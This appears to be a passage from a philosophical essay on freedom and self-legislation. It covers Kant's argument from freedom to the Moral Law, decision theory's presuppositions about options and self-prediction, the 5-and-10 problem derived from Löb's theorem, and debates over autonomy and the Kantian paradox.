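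Having both standpoints explains why morality takes the form of an "ought". A purely rational being would always follow the Moral Law, so "ought" would not apply to it. A being that belonged only to the world of sense would do whatever natural causes made it do. Someone who thinks of herself in both ways can see the law as her own and still fail to follow it. Kant adds that the intelligible world takes priority because it contains the ground of the world of sense.

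On the most natural reading, this breaks the circle by treating the fact that we think at all as evidence of freedom that has nothing to do with morality. Tenenbaum objects that thinking, such as having an idea of God, doesn't show that reason can move a person to act. He finds it hard to believe that someone who reasons about Newtonian mechanics has already committed herself to the Moral Law.

Tenenbaum thinks Kant wasn't trying to prove that we are free. On his reading, the two standpoints only show how obligation is possible, by showing how a being with desires could be subject to a law it doesn't always follow. We still learn that we are such beings through our awareness of the law. This fits Kant's summary, where he contrasts thinking of ourselves as free with thinking of ourselves as under obligation and doesn't claim to have proved freedom. It fits less well with his claim to have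 removed the suspicion that he could give no ground for the Moral Law at all. Tenenbaum has to say that showing the law to be possible is ground enough, which he admits may look unambitious.

Interpreters also disagree about whether Kant means two worlds or two ways of looking at one. If there are literally two, and natural causes fully determine an event in the world of sense, it seems that the event would have happened whatever the self in the other world did. Mieth and Rosenthal quote a dilemma from Lewis White Beck: if freedom in the intelligible world changes what happens here, then nature isn't uniform, and if it changes nothing, there is no point in calling it freedom.

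O'Neill rejects the two-worlds reading, and the closing pages of Kant's *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* support her view. There Kant describes the concept of the world of understanding as "only a standpoint" that reason must take to think of itself as practical. O'Neill takes talk of an intelligible world to mark a limit of human reason, which can't give a single account of both nature and freedom.

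Even if the practical standpoint isn't a view of another world, O'Neill argues that it is more than a habit we can't break. She draws on the *Critique of Pure Reason*, where Kant asks how we tell an objective sequence of events from the order in which we happen to notice things. I can look over a house starting with the roof or the door, but when I watch a ship sail downstream, I can't choose to see it downstream first. O'Neill argues that we understand that the ship's motion is out of our control only because other things are in our control. So anyone who gives up the standpoint of an agent must also give up causal knowledge, and with it the science that made freedom look doubtful. She grants that this doesn't refute a sceptic willing to give up both.

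It isn't clear that the contrast requires the kind of freedom Kant needs. An owl that turns its head changes the order in which it sees the trees, and natural causes may fully determine when it turns. I can distinguish the house from the ship only if my movements affect what I see, but they can do that even if earlier events caused them.

### The fact of reason

In the *Critique of Practical Reason*, published three years after the *Groundwork*, Kant reverses his argument and reasons from the Moral Law to our freedom. He now says that we can't derive the Moral Law from anything more basic, and he calls our consciousness of it a "fact of reason". Suppose a clerk's manager orders him to sign a false report or lose his job. The clerk may have no idea whether he'll refuse. But if he knows that he ought to refuse, and nobody ought to do what he can't, then he knows that he can refuse, even if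 all his desires are against it.

Kant avoids the circle by no longer using freedom as evidence for the Moral Law. He separates how we know something from what makes it so. We can infer a fire from smoke, for example, even though the fire causes the smoke. Similarly, we know of freedom through the Moral Law, which is its *ratio cognoscendi*, even though the law exists because of freedom, which is its *ratio essendi*.

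As a result, Kant has no argument to offer someone who doubts the moral law. If the clerk suspects that his sense of duty is just a product of his upbringing, Kant can't convince him otherwise by appealing to the clerk's freedom. In terms of Agrippa's trilemma, Kant has escaped the circle by stopping at something he doesn't prove. He considers this starting point certain and not arbitrary, but a moral sceptic has no reason to agree. The argument also doesn't help anyone who hopes to specify a free agent first and then find out whether morality binds it.

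Commentators disagree about how much Kant changed his mind. Tenenbaum says that Allison, Christine Korsgaard and Allen Wood all find in the earlier works some version of an argument from freedom to the Moral Law, which the later book would reverse. He doubts there was a reversal, since Kant never acknowledged one and had no important new considerations to prompt it. The main obstacle to his view is that Kant claims in the *Groundwork* to give a "deduction", or justification, of the supreme principle of morality, but in the later book calls such a deduction "vainly sought". Tenenbaum replies that Kant had two different things in mind. On his reading, Kant justifies in the *Groundwork* only the possibility that the law binds imperfect beings, and denies in the later book that we can prove, without relying on the law, that we are able to follow it.

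Ware sees a different continuity, arguing that in both books Kant treats the Moral Law as the law by which a free will causes things, a view that later drew Kant into a dispute with Karl Leonhard Reinhold about whether anyone can freely do wrong.

### What a presupposition can do

Presupposing freedom might mean using it as a premise. In that case it needs a proof, and Kant's circle is a serious defect unless the proof is independent of the Moral Law. It might instead mean that regarding ourselves as free is part of deliberating. This requires no proof, but it doesn't tell us whether we are free.

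Korsgaard thinks Kant was describing the standpoint of deliberation. In an example of hers that Tenenbaum discusses, neuroscientists control your mind through a device in your brain, and you know it. You decide to spend the morning working, and then it occurs to you that they must have programmed this decision. The thought doesn't help you decide anything. To do anything at all, you have to ignore the device and choose as if you were free, even if you believe you aren't.

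Tenenbaum replies that finding a fact irrelevant isn't the same as assuming it false. If you learned that you *were* free, this wouldn't help you decide how to spend the morning either, so we could equally say that you have to choose as if you were determined. He accepts that deliberating involves assuming something. It makes no sense for most of us to deliberate about whether to win the New York marathon, because deciding to win wouldn't bring it about. But this only shows that we have to assume our choices are effective, not that they're free.

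His other objection is that acting as if something were true gives us no reason to accept what follows from it. Someone playing tennis against Roger Federer has to play as if he could win. During the match a spectator offers him a bet that costs ten dollars if he loses and pays a million if he wins. The bet would be a good one if he really could win, but he can turn it down without being irrational. Likewise, even if we had to act as if we were free, that wouldn't give us a reason to accept the Moral Law.

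Kant replies that for practical purposes we don't need more. A law of conduct guides people when they deliberate, and someone who deliberates can't excuse herself by saying she may not be free. But he also says that if freedom contradicted the laws of nature, we would have to give up freedom, a condition that fits badly with Korsgaard's reading. So he needs the two standpoints to show that there is no contradiction. But he insists that nobody can explain how freedom is possible, and that we can only defend it against people who claim it is impossible.

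Mieth and Rosenthal suggest a way to strengthen the reply. The tennis player can think "I have to play as if I could win, but I can't" because thinking "I can't" isn't part of playing tennis. But "I have to regard myself as free, but perhaps I'm not" is a judgment, and whoever makes it has to regard it as reasoned. Since the presupposition of freedom covers beliefs as well as decisions, no one can suspend it and keep making judgments. They conclude that if Kant's argument works, it should simply convince us that we are free.

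Even so, we could be unable to doubt our freedom and still be wrong about it, like the swimmer who has to believe she can reach the shore. The reply also works only for freedom as rationality. A person can't sensibly argue that she is unable to follow an argument, but she can argue that natural causes produce all her judgments, or that her reason only ever serves her desires. If either is true, she can still deliberate as before, but she doesn't have the free will from which Kant derived the Moral Law.

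## Freedom as an assumption of decision theory

Kant held that nobody can deliberate without taking herself to be free, while his critics thought that deliberating requires less. We can use decision theory to check, because it turns deliberation into a calculation that we can search for the step that assumes freedom.

Suppose a farmer has to decide whether to cut her hay today or give it another week to grow. Cutting today is worth 60 to her. Waiting is worth 100 if the week stays dry and nothing if it rains, and she puts the chance of rain at 30%. These options, beliefs and values make up a *decision model*. The standard theory tells her to pick the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities:

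EU(cut) = 60

EU(wait) = 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 70

So she should wait. To get this result, we had to evaluate cutting too, although she isn't going to do it. The calculation doesn't establish that she could cut. Whoever built the model assumed that she could when they listed "cut" as an option.

### The possible and the rational

List (2024), in *Decision theory presupposes free will*, argues that this assumption amounts to free will, which on his account requires three things:

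- intentional agency: the agent pursues goals in an intelligible way
- alternative possibilities: the agent has more than one course of action to choose from
- causal control: the agent's intentions cause its actions, rather than brain processes below the level of intention

List argues here only for the first two and leaves causal control to his other work. He also sets aside "ultimate freedom", which would require control over the whole history of one's preferences, because he finds it unrealistically demanding. So the farmer can be free in his sense even if she never chose to care about hay, and Strawson's regress doesn't apply to her.

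List finds the alternative possibilities in the decision tree, a diagram that branches wherever the agent has a choice. Suppose that after waiting and cutting, the farmer can sell the hay or store it. Each complete path through her tree is one way things could go. At any branching point, or node, something is possible if it happens on at least one path that shares her route so far, and necessary if it happens on all of them. Once she has waited, selling and storing are both possible, and it is necessary that she waited. The theory then classifies one of the possible paths as rational, but the others remain possible. If only one path had been possible from the start, calling it rational would add nothing. And if she could only cut today but the theory recommended waiting, then by the theory's standard she ought to do something she can't.

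Economists who only want to predict behaviour also rely on options. They record what a person picks from various menus, such as an apple when she could have an apple or a banana, and infer her preferences from the pattern. List argues that without real alternatives, the record would have to describe what happens when somebody falsely believes she could have either fruit. If the false belief is hers, economists need to know what she believes before they can observe her choices, but the method was supposed to rely only on behaviour.

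One might instead count the banana as available to Alice if someone else, say Bob, would have taken it in the same situation. But if Alice could only have taken the apple and Bob only the banana, it's unclear why their situations count as the same. If we say they are the same because Alice and Bob have the same options, the definition of options is circular. List concludes that we have to take the availability of options as given.

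An option can also be defined in a way that fits determinism better than List allows. A chess program searches a tree of moves, and its code determines which one it will make. The moves it rejects are still possible in the sense that the rules permit them and the program would have made one of them if it had rated it higher. Similarly, we could say that the farmer can cut her hay today because she would do so if her beliefs or preferences were suitably different. List thinks definitions like this water down free will, and he requires that more than one future be really possible for the agent. But the economists' method doesn't seem to need that. They can put an apple and a banana within Alice's reach, check that nothing stops her from taking either, and see which she takes. So decision theory clearly presupposes options, but it is less clear that it presupposes more than one really possible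 future.

### A useful illusion

In *Free Will*, the economist Itzhak Gilboa (2008) agrees that decision theory needs free will, but he calls it an illusion that is essential to rational decision making. A rational person has to consider what would happen if she acted in various ways, and she has to learn from experience, including experience of herself. Gilboa knows that he'll choose coffee over tea and that he won't jump out of the window. When he compares jumping with not jumping, he is considering something he knows won't happen. He concludes that "we often need to consider as possible worlds that we know are impossible".

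List replies that Gilboa mistakes a predictable choice for the only possible one. List doesn't drink alcohol, so anyone who knows him can predict that he'll order a soft drink. He could still order a beer, though that would be irrational by his own standards. He distinguishes this from predicting an eclipse, where we calculate what the laws of nature necessitate. When we predict what he will drink, we assume he has a choice and expect him to make it sensibly.

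This shows that Gilboa can't get from "I know I won't jump" to "I can't jump". It doesn't show that jumping and not jumping are both really open to Gilboa, because the prediction about the drink would come out the same if List's preferences and the laws of nature together settled what he ordered. To show that, List needs a further argument. He thinks we should accept free will for the same reason physicists believe in gravity, which is that our best explanations require it. In this case, our best explanations of human behaviour require people to have alternatives. He considers this a provisional reason, not a proof. But an argument like this justifies believing only in what the explanations actually use. We also explain a chess program's moves by comparing them with the moves it could have made, and this gives us no reason to think that its code left more than one move possible.

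### Acts without probabilities

The farmer's model includes a probability of rain but no probability that she will wait. Spohn's *Foundations of Decision Theory and Free Will* treats this as a principle he first proposed in 1976, that a decision model must not contain probabilities for the acts under deliberation. His main reason is that they are unnecessary, since no rule for choosing the best option uses them. The farmer waits because 70 is more than 60, and learning that she is 90% likely to wait wouldn't change either number.

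He derives a second principle from this one, that acts are *exogenous*, meaning that the model leaves out their causes. The standard theory of causal diagrams lets us draw the model with arrows from causes to effects, and read those arrows off the probabilities. An act with no probability can't depend on anything else in the diagram, so no arrow leads into it. In this model, the farmer's decision affects the hay but has no causes. Spohn concludes that from her own perspective her act is uncaused, and so free in the sense that matters to the debate about free will. From an observer's perspective, her beliefs and desires caused it and may even have determined it.

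Spohn raises an objection to his own view. The observer has the complete diagram, and the farmer's is the same diagram with some arrows deleted, so it seems that the observer is right and that the farmer's freedom is only a result of what she left out. He replies that the observer's picture is incomplete without the farmer's. Psychologists explain behaviour partly by how far it meets standards of rationality, and to find out what those standards are, they have to ask what one ought to do, as an agent does. Spohn thinks even Laplace's demon, an imaginary being that knows every physical fact and law, would need a normative perspective of its own to understand what people mean when they argue about what to do.

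This is a good reason to think that we can't replace the agent's perspective with the observer's. But the lack of arrows leading into an act in the agent's model doesn't show that the act is free. The farmer's model also leaves out the causes of rain, and that doesn't show that the weather is free. If there is a difference, it must be that she could add the causes of rain to her model but can't add the causes of her own decision while she is still making it. That depends on whether people can predict their own acts while they deliberate.

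Even if Spohn is right, he has covered only the freedom to do what one wants. He grants that we don't choose our desires as we choose meals from a menu, so we still have to ask whether the will itself is free.

### Predicting one's own decision

*Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) gives an example in which self-prediction seems objectionable. A man who has come into some money tells a friend that he is going to gamble it away. He agrees that there are better uses for it, but he insists that he is only predicting what he'll do, and that anyone who knows him would predict the same. His evidence may be excellent, but he seems wrong to treat his own conduct as something to speculate about when it is up to him.

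Isaac Levi summed up the problem in the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction". In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) argues that an agent must regard each of her options as a serious possibility, meaning one compatible with everything she is certain of, and that she shouldn't assign any of them a probability. He supports the second claim with a bet. Suppose someone offers the farmer a ticket that pays $10 if she waits. She prefers waiting anyway, and she can make the ticket pay by waiting, so she should be willing to buy it at any price up to $10. If we measure how strongly people believe something by the odds they would accept on it, she is certain that she'll wait. But then cutting is no longer a serious possibility for her, and waiting is her only option. A theory of rational choice is supposed to narrow down a person's options, and here it would have none to rule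 out.

Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, rejects this way of measuring belief. He is confident that he'll fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars by doing so, he would lie awake worrying, so the bet would change the confidence it was supposed to measure. A bet on one's own choice has the same defect. The farmer's willingness to buy the ticket shows that she can make it pay, not how likely she already thought she was to wait.

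Hájek also objects that a rational person may doubt that she will be rational when the time comes, or may need time to work out which option is best. He adds that someone who is certain she won't drink petrol with dinner is still able to, so certainty doesn't remove an option in the ordinary sense.

He also points out that a ban on these probabilities would extend to other beliefs. Suppose he is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and he believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he can't say how likely he is to go to Iraq, he can't say how likely she is to worry, even though he isn't deliberating about her worrying.

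Levi's position is less extreme than his slogan. He allows that the farmer could assign probabilities to her own options without contradicting herself, but he thinks they wouldn't help her deliberate. Spohn similarly thinks that once the farmer sees that waiting is best, she can easily predict that she'll wait, but the prediction follows from her decision and contributes nothing to it. So the dispute is about whether such probabilities have any use.

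Hájek thinks they do. Brian Skyrms, for example, models deliberation as a process in which an agent starts with some probability for each option, raises it for the options that look better than her current average, and continues until one of them is nearly certain. The usual reading of Richard Jeffrey's decision theory also needs them. Jeffrey evaluates an act A by how likely various states S are if the agent performs it, and he uses the standard formula

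P(S | A) = P(S and A) / P(A)

in which the probability of the act appears on the bottom. The formula has an awkward consequence for anyone who is good at predicting herself. If she is certain that she won't do A, then P(A) is zero and she can't evaluate A at all. Hájek would prefer to treat P(S | A) as basic, so that it doesn't depend on P(A). This avoids dividing by zero, but it also removes one of the uses for probabilities of acts.

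James Joyce defends self-prediction for a different reason. In *Levi on causal decision theory* (2002), he agrees that an agent's beliefs about her own acts play no part in justifying those acts, but argues that the beliefs help to cause them. The farmer can't see herself as free to wait unless she believes that deciding to wait will make her wait. These beliefs are self-fulfilling, so she doesn't have to base them on her past behaviour. In *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* (2007), Joyce goes further, claiming that deliberating agents are free to believe what they want about their own actions.

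Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, think that most of this disagreement is about words. Frank Ramsey, who first worked out how to measure degrees of belief by people's choices between gambles, would have classed as an intention what Joyce calls a belief about one's present act. Ramsey's method can't measure a belief about the choice a person is now making, because that choice is part of the measurement. We could add such beliefs in some other way, even by letting the agent's phone estimate how likely she is to do various things and counting its estimates as hers. But Liu and Price think both sides accept what Joyce calls the Evidential Autonomy Thesis, that an agent who is deliberating may ignore any evidence about what she is likely to do. Vavova, replying to Hájek, likewise takes the thesis to be about whether to take such evidence into account.

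This seems right about the act she is now deciding on, but it would be bad advice about later acts. If the man with the money knows that he always gambles on Saturdays, he has a good reason to give the money to his sister on Friday. Spohn's principle allows this reasoning because it applies only to the act being decided on, and on Friday that act is handing over the money.

Where a prediction comes from may matter more than whether someone makes one. Baker, in *Deliberators Must Be Imperfect*, sees no problem with an agent who knows what she'll do because she has just decided to do it. He thinks deliberation becomes pointless when she is certain for some other reason, such as a complete scan of her brain. He considers David Hunt's objection that inferring "I can't do otherwise" from "I won't do otherwise" is reasoning like a fatalist. Baker answers that a perfectly rational being who knew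 everything would have to reason that way, and so couldn't deliberate. People don't come close to knowing that much about themselves, but a computer program might, because it can have a complete copy of its own code and prove things about what that code will do.

### Löb's theorem

To see what happens to such a program, we need a result that Martin Löb published in 1955. Let T be a formal theory of arithmetic, strong enough to reason about computer programs and about its own proofs. Write □P for "T proves P". We might expect T to prove □P → P for every sentence P, since this only means that whatever T proves is true. Löb showed that T can do so only when it proves P as well:

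If T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

The proof uses a sentence L that amounts to "if T proves L, then P". L can refer to itself through the same kind of coding that lets a program refer to its own code. Assume that T proves □P → P.

1. Suppose that T proves L. Then T proves □L → P, because that is what L amounts to.
2. T can also check its own proof of L, so T proves □L.
3. Putting these together, T proves P. So if T proves L, it proves P.
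4. T can follow steps 1 to 3 itself, so T proves □L → □P.
5. We assumed that T proves □P → P. Combining this with step 4, T proves □L → P.
6. But □L → P is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
7. Then, as in step 2, T proves □L, and by step 5 it proves P.

So it is dangerous for T to prove that a particular sentence is true if T can prove it, because T can then prove the sentence itself.

### Taking 5 dollars instead of 10

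A program A can take either a 5-dollar note or a 10-dollar note. A second program, U, pays it whatever it takes. A has access to the code of both programs, and it searches through all the proofs in T up to some maximum length N. It is looking for a proof of any sentence of the form

"If A takes 5, U pays *x*, and if A takes 10, U pays *y*"

in which *x* is greater than *y*. If it finds one, it takes 5. Otherwise it takes 10.

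This looks like a cautious design, since A gives up the larger note only if it can prove that the smaller one pays more. But consider the following sentence, which we can call P:

"If A takes 5, U pays 5, and if A takes 10, U pays 0."

The "if" here is the material conditional of elementary logic, which is true whenever its first part is false.

1. Suppose that T proves P.
2. Then A finds a proof that 5 pays more than 10, so it takes 5.
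3. U pays it 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. A doesn't take 10, so the second half of P is true as well, because its first part is false.
5. So if T proves P, then P is true.
6. Steps 1 to 5 use only the code of A and U, so T can follow them too. T therefore proves □P → P.
7. By Löb's theorem, T proves P.
8. So A finds such a proof and takes the 5 dollars.

Strictly, □P has to mean here that T has a proof of P of length at most N, since A can't search forever. A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length applies if N is large enough.

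Researchers who study the foundations of agency call this the 5-and-10 problem. It is strange because the program hasn't made a mistake in logic. The sentence "if A takes 10 then U pays 0" is true, but only because A doesn't take 10. T also proves the sensible sentence, "if A takes 10 then U pays 10", and the two together imply that A won't take 10. The proof is self-fulfilling, like the beliefs Joyce thinks free agents have about their own acts, but here it costs the agent 5 dollars.

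*The material conditional is sufficient to model deliberation* defends using this simple "if" in models of choice, partly on the grounds that the usual alternative is much more complicated because it requires us to specify which worlds are most similar to each possible world. The material conditional works well while every option remains open. But once an agent has ruled an option out, every statement about what would follow from it becomes true, including that it would pay nothing and that it would pay a million dollars. This problem is the logical counterpart of dividing by zero in Jeffrey's formula.

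### Keeping the options open

In one repair, A first searches for a proof that it won't take 10, and takes 10 if it finds one. Otherwise, it does the same for 5. If both searches fail, it compares the payments as before.

Suppose T proved P. Since T also proves that taking 10 pays 10, it would prove that A won't take 10. A would find this proof and take 10, and U would pay it 10, so P would be false. So as long as T proves only truths, it can't prove P within the range of the search, and A takes the 10 dollars. The new searches must allow somewhat longer proofs than the comparison does, because otherwise A might find the proof of P but miss the longer proof that combines it with the sensible sentence.

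If T proves only truths, A never has to act against a proof, because the rule makes certain proofs impossible. T can't prove that A will take 10, for example, even when this is true. Such a proof would also show that A won't take 5, and A would respond by taking 5. The programmer has in effect made the program meet Levi's demand that every option remain a serious possibility.

The programmer has to choose which options get this protection, and the rule ignores how good they are. If Gilboa followed it, a proof that he won't jump out of the window would make him jump. This is harmless if the proofs are reliable, but a flaw in T could make the program take the worst option on its list. The rule only prevents A from proving that it won't take an option, and doesn't guarantee that A will reach sensible conclusions about every option in more complicated situations.

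Another repair is to limit the length of the proofs A examines. A can prove that taking 10 pays 10 by reading one line of U's code, whereas the argument through Löb's theorem is much longer. If the limit N falls between the lengths of these two proofs, A finds the sensible one and misses the other. Any limit stops A from learning its choice by tracing its own code step by step, because a full record of its search would be longer than any proof it examines. But the argument through Löb's theorem doesn't require tracing the search, so the limit has to be tight to exclude it. In a more complicated world, the sensible proofs may also be long, and a tight limit would exclude them too. This repair stipulates that the agent mustn't think for too long, and the programmer has to know the right limit in advance.

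Spohn's exogenous acts suggest a more direct solution. We can remove A's code from the calculation and compute what U returns when we set the act to 5 and when we set it to 10. The results are 5 and 10, and no proof about A can affect them. But we have to specify which part of the world counts as the act. Hájek describes a person who believes his twin will choose whatever he chooses. If U contained a second copy of A, we would have to decide whether setting A's act also sets the copy's, and the idea of an exogenous act doesn't determine the answer.

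### Freedom or ignorance

With each of these repairs, the program's code still determines what it does. Someone with more time than A could run the repaired program and prove that it takes 10. So the options are open only in the sense that A can't prove, within its limits, which one it will take.

Some people think that what we call making a choice is really learning which possible world we live in. *Decisions are not about changing the world*, a post on an online forum, compares an agent to a passenger in a car who keeps seeing new landscapes.

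The comparison is incomplete because a passenger's looking has no effect on where the road goes, whereas what A does depends on how it compares the payments. If U paid 20 dollars for taking the 5-dollar note, A would find a proof of this and take that note instead. The farmer's decision depends on her reasoning in the same way, and she finds out what she is going to do by deciding it.

But ignorance alone isn't freedom either. A calculator halfway through a long division doesn't yet have its answer, and we don't think it is free to give a different one. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) discusses the claim that if an agent is free to choose, we can't always predict what she does, even with full information about her and even if she doesn't choose at random. But defeating predictions doesn't make an agent free, just as it doesn't make the double pendulum free. Even a lamp could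 defeat predictions if it were wired to do the opposite of whatever prediction someone enters.

Because the program doesn't know its own output, it can compare its options before logic rules one of them out. Deliberation requires this, and the farmer needs it too. It is much less than Kant meant by acting under the idea of freedom, and it doesn't require List's fork in the road. It also doesn't change the standard the program uses to compare its options. A takes the larger payment because a programmer wrote that rule, and keeping both notes available doesn't let A choose whether to follow the rule.

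## Self-legislation: giving oneself a law

The program that takes the 10-dollar note follows a rule it had no part in making. Kant thought that rational agents, by contrast, give themselves their principles. This is the literal meaning of "autonomy", from the Greek words for "self" and "law". If the idea makes sense, it explains how a person can follow a law without submitting to anything outside her. But it is hard to say how anyone could give herself a law that binds her.

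### The Kantian paradox

Suppose a car salesman makes it a law for himself never to lie to customers. If he does this because lies harm people who trust him, he already had a reason not to lie, and he didn't impose that reason on himself. If he has no reason, he could just as well have made it a law never to sell a green car, and it's unclear why either law should stop him when breaking it would win him a sale.

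In 2002, Terry Pinkard, a Hegel scholar, described the problem that critics of Kant now call the "Kantian paradox". On his reading, Kant thinks a principle binds us only if we have imposed it on ourselves. We presumably need a reason to impose it, but if we already had that reason, we did not impose it on ourselves. *Autonomy Without Paradox* (Kleingeld and Willaschek, 2019) quotes Pinkard's version.

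The salesman might answer that he had imposed the earlier reason on himself too. But then we can ask why he did that, which leads back to Strawson's series of principles P1, P2 and so on. O'Shea, in *A Law of One's Own*, raises this problem for "radical constructivists", who hold that all authority over what we do ultimately comes from laws we give ourselves. They have to explain why anyone should start legislating and which laws she should choose. O'Shea thinks they can't, because self-legislation is arbitrary without earlier norms and redundant if there are any.

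Another problem is that if the salesman's law binds him only because he willed it, he can will it away. He might do so a month later, when he could make a large sale by lying about a car's mileage. He couldn't do this with a promise to a customer, because only the customer could release him from it. Khurana (2013), in *Paradoxes of Autonomy*, discusses a passage in the *Metaphysics of Morals* where Kant raises this difficulty about duties to oneself. Whoever puts someone under an obligation can also release him, so a person who plays both parts seems never to be under an obligation at all. Kant replies that a person, considered as a free and rational being, places obligations on himself considered as a being with natural desires. But this helps only if the rational being isn't free to grant a release, and then we need to know what determines the law it lays down.

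Even if the salesman never repeals his law, it still depends on his having made it. Someone who had never made such a law could lie with a clear conscience, whereas Kant thought the Moral Law binds everyone unconditionally.

Some philosophers accept that self-legislation is partly arbitrary. According to O'Shea, Sharon Street thinks that what a person has reason to do depends on her own judgments, which only have to be consistent with each other. A factory owner can't adopt both a law of always maximising profit and a law of never profiting from unsafe working conditions, but she can drop whichever one she likes. This position is coherent, and it avoids the paradox by giving up the idea of a law that binds a person even when she would rather it didn't, which is what made self-legislation attractive to Kant.

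### Whether anyone makes the Moral Law

In the *Metaphysics of Morals* Kant distinguishes the author of a law from the author of the obligation to obey it. As Kleingeld and Willaschek explain, some commentators use this distinction to argue that reason fixes the content of the Moral Law, while each of us gives it its binding force. Similarly, a country that adopts its neighbour's building code doesn't decide what makes a wall safe, but the code binds its builders because their parliament adopted it.

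This would explain why the salesman can't create a moral duty not to sell green cars. It doesn't solve the problem of release, because a parliament that adopts a building code can also repeal it. It doesn't resolve the paradox either, because if unsafe walls were already a good reason to have the code, we can still ask whether the builders were free to ignore that reason until parliament voted.

The salesman could not repeal the law if he, as an individual, had never passed it. Many interpreters therefore say that the legislator is reason as such, or the rational will we all share. Reath (1994), in *Legislating the Moral Law*, works out what this could mean while keeping as much as he can of the ordinary idea of legislation. An ordinary legislator has some discretion over what the law will be, and by enacting it she gives people reasons they didn't have before.

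Reath thinks no individual has this discretion over the Moral Law, which comes from what it is to have a rational will. He reconstructs Kant's reasoning roughly as follows. To act for reasons is to guide oneself by justifications. This leads to the idea of a complete justification, one that any rational agent would have to accept whatever she wanted. So there is a highest principle for acting on reasons, which is to act only on maxims that everyone could accept as sufficient. The rational will is a "law to itself" in the sense that its own nature is enough to yield the principle that governs it. Reath says "You and I have no say in this" and admits that the argument has gaps.

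Reath makes a stronger claim about particular moral laws. He illustrates it with a professor who sets demanding but fair rules for her course. Some students follow them for the sake of grades or out of habit. Others work through her reasons for adopting the rules and comply for those reasons. These students don't experience the rules as an imposition, and they relate to them much as she does. Reath thinks that everyone is in this position with unconditional moral requirements. Since such a requirement can't get its authority from what we want, it must get it from the reasoning that shows it to be valid. When the salesman works out why he mustn't lie, he goes through the same reasoning as a legislator enacting the law would, so we have to regard him as legislating.

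The comparison is weaker than it looks, because understanding why a rule is right isn't the same as making it. A student who follows Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes reasons just as Euclid did, but neither of them makes the theorem true. Reath answers that moral reasoning is more like passing a bill. On his account, the Moral Law is a constitution that sets out a procedure, and a maxim becomes a law for everyone only when someone takes it through that procedure. People also have discretion, since they have to think of the maxims and a moral problem may have several good solutions. Still, they don't decide which maxims pass, just as members of a parliament could propose any bill but have no choice in how to vote if their constitution settled that for them.

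Reath doesn't use self-legislation to explain why the Moral Law binds us. He makes the point by discussing Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who thought that laws are legitimate only if the citizens enact them together. A citizen who seriously asks why she should obey a particular law wants to know what made it a good law, so telling her that she took part in the vote doesn't answer her question. If that is right, Pinkard's paradox rests on the mistaken assumption that a law binds us because we imposed it.

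O'Neill, who identifies the principles of reason with those that thinkers can follow without outside authority, also makes reason the legislator. O'Shea objects that O'Neill holds rival theories to a standard her own can't meet. O'Neill rejects theories that start from an objective good, because people who don't share their metaphysical assumptions would find them only conditionally reasoned. But her own principle matters to people because they need to communicate and coordinate. A hermit who wanted neither would have no evident reason to adopt it. O'Neill can reply that human beings always have some projects that need other people's help. O'Shea doubts that this is true of every possible rational agent, and a principle of reason as such would have to hold for all of them.

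### A law without a legislator

Kleingeld and Willaschek think these difficulties come from a misreading. In their view, Kant never clearly claims that anyone legislates the Moral Law, whether as an individual or as reason in general. They take it to be a principle of practical reason that rests on nothing more fundamental, and they compare it to the laws of logic. Nobody enacted the principle that a statement and its denial can't both be true, and someone who contradicts himself can't excuse himself by saying he never agreed to it.

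They argue that the laws we are to regard as self-given are particular moral laws, such as the law against lying. The Moral Law requires us to act as if our maxims were to become universal laws, so the laws we imagine ourselves giving are those we reach by applying it. In the best-known passage on the topic, which fits this reading, Kant writes that the will "must also be viewed as self-legislating" and explains that it legislates through its maxims. He uses "autonomy" 25 times in the *Groundwork*, but "self-legislating" only here.

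Kant also doesn't mention self-legislation when he asks, in the last part of the *Groundwork*, why the Moral Law binds us, though we would expect him to say there that we gave it to ourselves. He writes instead that the law interests us because it is valid for us. When he calls it the principle of autonomy, he means that it commands autonomy, which doesn't imply that the law results from autonomy.

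Kleingeld, in *Moral Autonomy as Political Analogy*, finds support in lectures on natural law that Kant gave while he was writing the *Groundwork*. Kant told his students that a state's laws are just only if the whole people could have agreed to them. He called this imagined agreement an original contract. It serves to test proposed laws, and he insisted that it didn't have to be a historical event. On Kleingeld's reading, moral autonomy is a similar test. The salesman imagines that by lying to make a sale he is laying down a law for everyone, and asks whether he could still will to lie. When he finds that he couldn't, he has learned that lying is wrong rather than passed a law that he could later repeal.

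Some passages don't fit Kleingeld and Willaschek's reading easily. Kant says a person who does his duty has a certain dignity because he is "lawgiving with respect to" the moral law and subject to it only for that reason. Kleingeld and Willaschek take "the moral law" here to mean any particular moral law. Elsewhere Kant seems to say that every rational will imposes on itself the Moral Law, not just particular moral laws, and they take "imposing" to mean acknowledging its authority. They claim only that no passage has to be read in the usual way and that their reading makes better sense of the whole, which seems fair.

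If nobody legislates the Moral Law, there is no need for a prior reason to legislate it, and no legislator could repeal it. But this solution also means that an agent doesn't give herself her most basic principle. It is hers only because she finds it in her own reason. Reath derived the Moral Law from the nature of a rational will, whereas Kleingeld and Willaschek think it has no deeper ground, not even in the fact that we are agents. If someone asks why she should accept it, the only answer left is Kant's fact of reason.

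### Making a law one's own

O'Shea thinks that a law can have authority before anyone legislates it, and that a person can give it to herself just by making it her own. To do so, she has to understand why it has authority. She also has to bring her feelings into line with it, because someone who resents a law she believes in is still at odds with herself.

He traces this idea back to before Kant. Paul wrote that Gentiles who follow their consciences are a law unto themselves, and Thomas Aquinas took him to mean that they recognise natural law through reason. Christian Wolff, a German philosopher of the generation before Kant, thought that a reasonable person needs no superior, because her reason tells her what the law of nature requires. An unreasonable person, in Wolff's view, does the right thing only from fear of punishment or hope of reward, as a child might.

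One salesman may tell the truth because he is afraid of being sued, and another because he sees why his customers deserve it. Both keep the same law, but only the second has made it his own. It isn't paradoxical that he had a reason to do this, since O'Shea never claims that the law gets its authority from him. He can break the law or stop caring about it, but he can't release himself from it.

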